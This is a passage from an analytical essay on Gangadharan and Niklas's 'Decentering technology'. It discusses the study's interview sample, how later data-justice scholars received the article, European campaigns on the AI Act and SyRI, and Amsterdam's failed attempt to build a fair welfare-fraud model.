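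The contrast is real but less sharp than the article makes it seem. A digital rights organisation joined an LGBTQ group and an antidiscrimination group to oppose the collection of data on same-sex couples by Polish prosecutors. Another interviewee from the digital and consumer rights category criticised digital rights groups for failing to "connect with disadvantage". Groups can also have good tactical reasons to speak for everyone, because a privacy law that wins broad support can protect a minority too, as the rules on sensitive data did in Sweden.

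### The limits of the sample

Gangadharan and Niklas aimed for roughly equal numbers of organisations from northern, southern, eastern and western Europe, but say they had none from the south. (They evidently do not count Croatia as southern.) They doubt that southern groups would have changed the results much, because human rights and digital rights groups each tend to share ideas and habits across borders. This is plausible but untested, and they ask for more research on differences between countries. The gap matters because many migrants first enter the EU's databases in Greece, Italy and Spain.

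They also interviewed only professional organisations, not social movements. Almost all the interviews took place before March 2018, when newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused social media data to influence elections. Interviewees might have had more to say about automated systems a few months later. The sample included only four antipoverty groups and seven digital or consumer rights groups, so one or two outspoken people could easily skew the findings for a whole category. The remark about having no mandate, for example, came from one person.

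Political representation, the third of Fraser's dimensions, hardly came up. A few interviewees said that data could help minorities shape policy, and there was some support for involving people in designing automated welfare. Gangadharan and Niklas call representation a "blind spot" and suggest that this may be partly because they chose to interview professional organisations. The interviews therefore give good examples of misrecognition and maldistribution, but little evidence that European groups saw all three injustices as connected.

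### Two readings of the same interviews

In their 2018 report, Gangadharan and Niklas conclude that the organisations had limited knowledge and experience of automated systems. They recommend training, new technical staff, regular contact between sectors and partnerships with journalists. They also want privacy groups to learn more about discrimination. In the article, they acknowledge that many people would try to bridge the divisions, but say that the divisions help to explain what decentering means. In their view, groups that paid little attention to algorithms "already have a decentered approach".

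Some quotations support the article's reading. The antipoverty interviewee who asked about the aims of automated welfare was looking for the policy behind the program. Another interviewee deliberately put everyday discrimination first, saying that their country still lacked an adequate legal framework for it, so moving on to electronic forms would be "a very big jump".

Other quotations support the report's reading. One interviewee said of government data-sharing policies that "we have no idea whose data is being shared". Another called algorithmic discrimination "very sublime, sophisticated" and said their organisation had a lot of other work to do. Gangadharan and Niklas quote this second remark to show that such groups had more pressing concerns. But the article omits the same person's comment in the report that they would like to learn more about technology and would probably take up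 any opportunity to do so.

The article also doesn't include online hate speech among its themes, although eight groups brought it up when discussing data-driven discrimination. Many mentioned it first when describing their digital work. For these groups at least, some problems with technology were already pressing.

The two readings are partly compatible. A campaigner can understand why police target Roma without knowing how a risk score works. In their July 2018 blog post, *Data-driven discrimination*, Niklas and Peña Gangadharan describe human rights organisations as "ill-equipped" to help people affected by opaque algorithms, but also call a lack of technical knowledge the "easy" explanation for the organisations' low involvement.

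Still, people can only see through a technology if they know something about it. The organisations knew the Roma register, the Warsaw proposal and the PESEL system well, and they traced the harm to prejudice and policy, so the article's reading is convincing for databases. But few had similar experience of automated systems, and someone who has never heard of algorithmic discrimination cannot have decided that it is a secondary problem. The report's reading is therefore more convincing for algorithms.

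Training does not necessarily make an organisation put technology first. One human rights group in the study already had an in-house technology expert and was looking for a technology lawyer. When planning its strategy, it considered a separate technology programme but decided to make technology part of all its existing work.

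## Reception, and European civil society since 2019

Most scholars who cite *Decentering technology* do so approvingly, and nobody appears to have published a sustained rebuttal. The most useful disagreement comes from researchers who share its politics but think data does more to produce injustice than the article allows. Since 2019, European digital rights groups have worked more closely with anti-racism and anti-poverty groups, although their priorities still tend to differ.

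### The special issue

The special issue's editors, Dencik and colleagues, read the article partly as a warning to their own field. They describe it as a reminder of the dangers of separating data from history, "even within a framework of data justice". The editors ran the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, so the criticism of data justice applied to them too.

Anna Lauren Hoffmann, an information scholar at the University of Washington who had attended the same Leiden workshop, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *Where fairness fails* (2019), she argues that fairness research repeats three weaknesses of American antidiscrimination law. She limits her argument to the United States.

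The first weakness is the search for a culprit. In 1978 the legal scholar Alan David Freeman showed that the US Supreme Court had come to expect victims to identify a blameworthy person and trace a specific harm to that person's conduct. Courts could then ignore everything else that kept the victim at a disadvantage. Hoffmann thinks researchers do something similar when they blame "bad data" or a "bad algorithm" instead of a "bad actor". They may accept that nobody intended any harm, but they still look for one faulty part and treat the history behind it as outside their responsibility.

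The second is a habit of taking social categories as given. Michael Kearns and colleagues had proposed a way to check fairness across a very large number of combinations of attributes, such as race and gender. Hoffmann calls this an improvement, but says that intersectionality also requires researchers to ask how institutions create those categories and rank the people in them. She adds that fairness researchers study disadvantage but seldom ask how a system comes to favour some people.

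The third problem Hoffmann identifies is a focus on rights, opportunities and resources. The internet researcher Safiya Noble documented degrading Google results for the search "black girls". Google could adjust its rankings or pay compensation, but Hoffmann doubts that either would repair the harm to people's dignity.

Hoffmann also objects to equal error rates on the practical ground that people differ in their ability to contest a mistake. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups. Most people in the first group have the time and money to appeal, and 80 win. In the second group, only 30 win. An auditor who checked the original decisions would find no gap, yet 20 people in the first group and 70 in the second would end up without their money.

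This supports the claim that technical correction is not enough. But Hoffmann gives technology a larger role than Gangadharan and Niklas do. They say technology may amplify the ideas people use to rank one another but does not generate them, whereas she says data and algorithms help produce social meaning. She criticises the assumption that an algorithm is like a rock in a stream, which disturbs the water without being part of it, and the "adjunct" in Gangadharan and Niklas's argument resembles that rock. The search results fit Hoffmann's view better. The stereotypes existed before Google, but its ranking system selected them and presented them as the most relevant information about a group of people.

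Silvia Masiero and Soumyo Das's study in the same issue also complicates the "adjunct" claim. They interviewed people who received subsidised food in India after the government built its biometric identity system into the scheme. According to Dencik and colleagues, Masiero and Das identified legal, design-related and informational injustices that had not existed before. Technology had therefore done more than amplify an old harm. Masiero and Das also connect these injustices to the government's move from subsidised food towards cash payments, a policy that a researcher looking only at the biometric system could easily miss.

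In an Australian study in the issue, Sora Park and Justine Humphry examined Nadia, a digital assistant intended for people using the country's disability insurance scheme. Disabled people helped develop it, but problems during implementation undermined their efforts to make it inclusive. This finding is awkward for data justice researchers who put their hopes in participatory design.

### Another use of Fraser

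Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero cite Gangadharan and Niklas's doubts about whether technologists should define fairness and act as "arbiters of justice claims". They also endorse decentering technology, and add that the right way to define or solve a problem may have nothing to do with data. Yet they use Fraser's theory to argue that theorists of justice have paid too little attention to data.

Their reason is that data systems influence how people argue about justice, as well as how institutions treat them. They take Fraser's three questions in turn:

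- **What** is at stake? A complaint about data could concern who owns it, what others infer from it, or how people produce it and give it meaning.
- **Who** counts? The people who make decisions with data may be far from those affected, and information about one person can shape decisions about many others.
- **How** should people settle disputes? Technology companies have taken over some of the work of governing, and it is unclear whether courts, governments or software designers should have the final word.

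Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero keep closer to Fraser's own meaning here than Gangadharan and Niklas, who match her questions to the three injustices. Gangadharan and Niklas ask where discrimination comes from, while Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero ask why disputes about justice have become so hard to settle, and data is part of their answer.

The two positions are compatible. A landlord might reject a tenant because of a score that a foreign company calculated from other people's records. The prejudice behind the rejection may be very old, but the tenant also has to find out who is responsible, which country's law applies and whether anyone can overturn the score. Those difficulties give researchers a reason to study data closely even if technology never creates a new prejudice.

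### Later scholarship

Cardiff University's repository lists 49 citations of Gangadharan and Niklas's article in Scopus, a database of academic literature, but gives no date for the count. Citation counts include brief mentions as well as serious discussions.

Lina Dencik has discussed the paper in the most depth. In *'Rescuing' data justice?* (2025), she argues that European policymakers, companies and campaigners have narrowed data justice to individual rights and forms of ethics that suit the market. She wants to recover a more collective idea of justice, and draws on the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought justice concerned how people relate to one another in all parts of life, including outside public institutions. Her examples include Germany and Sweden, where works councils and similar arrangements give employees a say in how companies are run. She says such workplaces are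 much better equipped to deal with the injustices of data systems.

Dencik repeats the article's doubts about technologists as arbiters and presents decentering as a way to resist individual and market-based versions of data justice. She also concludes that decentering would require a "radical shift" in who takes part in decisions, a point that Gangadharan and Niklas leave undeveloped. This addition is useful because their interviews contained so little about political representation.

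Dencik's other use of the article is less convincing. She cites it for the claim that digital and human rights organisations dominate policy debates, often at the expense of social justice and community groups. The interviews did not measure whom policymakers listened to, and Gangadharan and Niklas classed most of the general human rights groups as already having a decentered approach.

Other recent work addresses similar questions without necessarily building on the article. In *The politics of data justice*, Akbari (2024) distinguishes five conceptions of data justice, including one based on abnormal justice. Akbari argues that many participatory proposals offer people a choice between leaving a system and speaking up within it, and that researchers have said little about what participation could mean under authoritarian governments. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* uses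 34 interviews with call-centre workers in Britain and Greece to examine how workers experience algorithmic management. The Greek interviews cover southern Europe, the region missing from Gangadharan and Niklas's sample.

Fairness researchers also still discuss oppression at their own conference. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, uses Iris Marion Young's philosophy to examine the conditions in which data-driven systems may "reinforce and introduce" social injustice. The word "introduce" again implies that technology is more than an adjunct.

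Software engineers and social scientists still write about fairness very differently. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from the humanities and social sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in the distribution of a system's results, and 39 discussed techniques for changing the algorithm or model. Of the 25 articles, 23 treated fairness as a product of history, power and structural inequality, and seven considered refusing some technologies altogether.

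The contrast partly results from how Valença and de Souza Santos chose the articles. One of their criteria for the second group was that a study should criticise engineers' approaches to fairness, so they were bound to find much criticism there. Some of the engineering reviews also acknowledged that statistical methods cannot reach the root causes of discrimination. The comparison cites Hoffmann's article but not Gangadharan and Niklas's.

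### Cooperation between campaigners

According to LSE, the findings of its research "inspired" the creation of a practical project, the Justice, Equity and Technology Table. LSE's summary says that many groups put marginalised people's experiences first when dealing with "new, automated technologies". This exaggerates the interview findings, since few of the groups had dealt with automated systems.

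Some people in the digital rights movement were making similar criticisms by 2021. Nani Jansen Reventlow was then the director of the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports court cases about digital rights in Europe. In *Why tech needs to focus on the needs of marginalized groups* (2021), she complains that discussions of harm to these groups too often concentrate on "fixing technology". She wants the groups to take part in designing and introducing technology.

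Digital rights and welfare groups had by then won an important case together against SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from different agencies to look for possible welfare fraud. A court in The Hague stopped the system's use in February 2020, relying on the right to private life. A right that belongs to everyone therefore protected people in the poor neighbourhoods where the government had used SyRI, much as data protection law had helped Roma in Sweden.

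Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero's examples of success also include a British campaign against an algorithm said to target disabled benefit claimants. But the headline of the newspaper report they cite, from November 2021, is about campaigners urging the government to reveal the algorithm, so the government had evidently not done so by then.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act brought more groups together. In November 2021 more than 100 other organisations joined European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, in issuing a statement on the draft law. Organisations working for undocumented migrants and disabled people helped to write it. The signatories called for bans on predictive policing and on some uses of AI in migration control, and for a right to redress for people affected by AI systems. The European Network Against Racism had already published material on technology and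 structural discrimination in 2020. Dencik cites this material as an example of looking beyond a system's technical features.

These campaigns show that the groups could cooperate, which many of them had found difficult in 2017 and 2018, but not that digital rights groups had decentered technology. A campaign about an AI law has to start with AI, and an antiracist group that joins one may be adapting to its partners' priorities. Dencik reports research from 2022 which found that European civil society still often put privacy and free expression ahead of racism and poverty.

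The final law, which the EU adopted in 2024, gave the campaigners only part of what they wanted. Dencik argues that it treats risks to fundamental rights mainly as technical features of a system, such as opacity or biased data. Lawmakers then respond with impact assessments, more data collection and attempts to remove bias from algorithms. Police and migration authorities can also register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database, which makes it harder for campaigners to find out about them.

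The law's obligations on technical standards also leave a gap, according to an analysis published by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. They cover only high-risk systems, which leaves out many widely used ones, including those for content moderation. This matters to groups concerned with online hate speech, including some interviewed in 2017 and 2018.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

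Amsterdam tried to build the kind of corrected system that fairness researchers recommend. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI*, part of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

The city wanted a program called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud, a job caseworkers did at the time. Developers trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations. It used 15 characteristics of each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age. Tests nevertheless showed that it wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers reduced this gap by giving different weights to the cases in the training data.

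In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November.

The first result fits Pedreschi and colleagues' finding that a program can discriminate without using sensitive attributes. The second shows that a correction that works on old records may fail on new applicants. Amsterdam had money, outside advice and a sincere wish to be fair, so its failure is good evidence that technical correction can be difficult even when judged only by technical measures of fairness. But this was one model in one city, and another attempt might have worked. Fairness research was also useful here, because the city found both problems by comparing error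 rates.

A council representing welfare recipients had objected to the city using such a program on people who were asking for help, a concern that better error rates could not resolve. This is close to what Gangadharan and Niklas recommend, since it starts from the claimants' position and the policy of treating them as possible cheats. That policy would have remained even if Smart Check had been perfectly balanced. It also remained after the program's cancellation, which returned the choice of whom to investigate to caseworkers like those whose past investigations had been used to train the program.

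### Sensitive data in the AI Act

Developers usually need to know people's ethnicity, nationality or other characteristics to tell whether a program treats groups differently. European data protection law restricts the use of much of this information. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers had to secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended.

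In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider exception as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. It would cover AI systems and models outside the high-risk category, apply to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it, and require the processing to be "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary". More than 100 civil society organisations and trade unions had already urged the Commission to abandon the package, which they saw as a threat to existing digital rights.

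The exception has a narrow purpose and helps the case for equality data less than it first appears to. A provider can use ethnic data to test a program that allocates school places, but it may not share the data and must eventually delete it. The exception therefore does not help a campaigner who wants to prove that a city sends Roma children to special schools. The special schools described in the interviews had no such program to test, and the AI Act did not require their heads to find out how many of the pupils were Roma.
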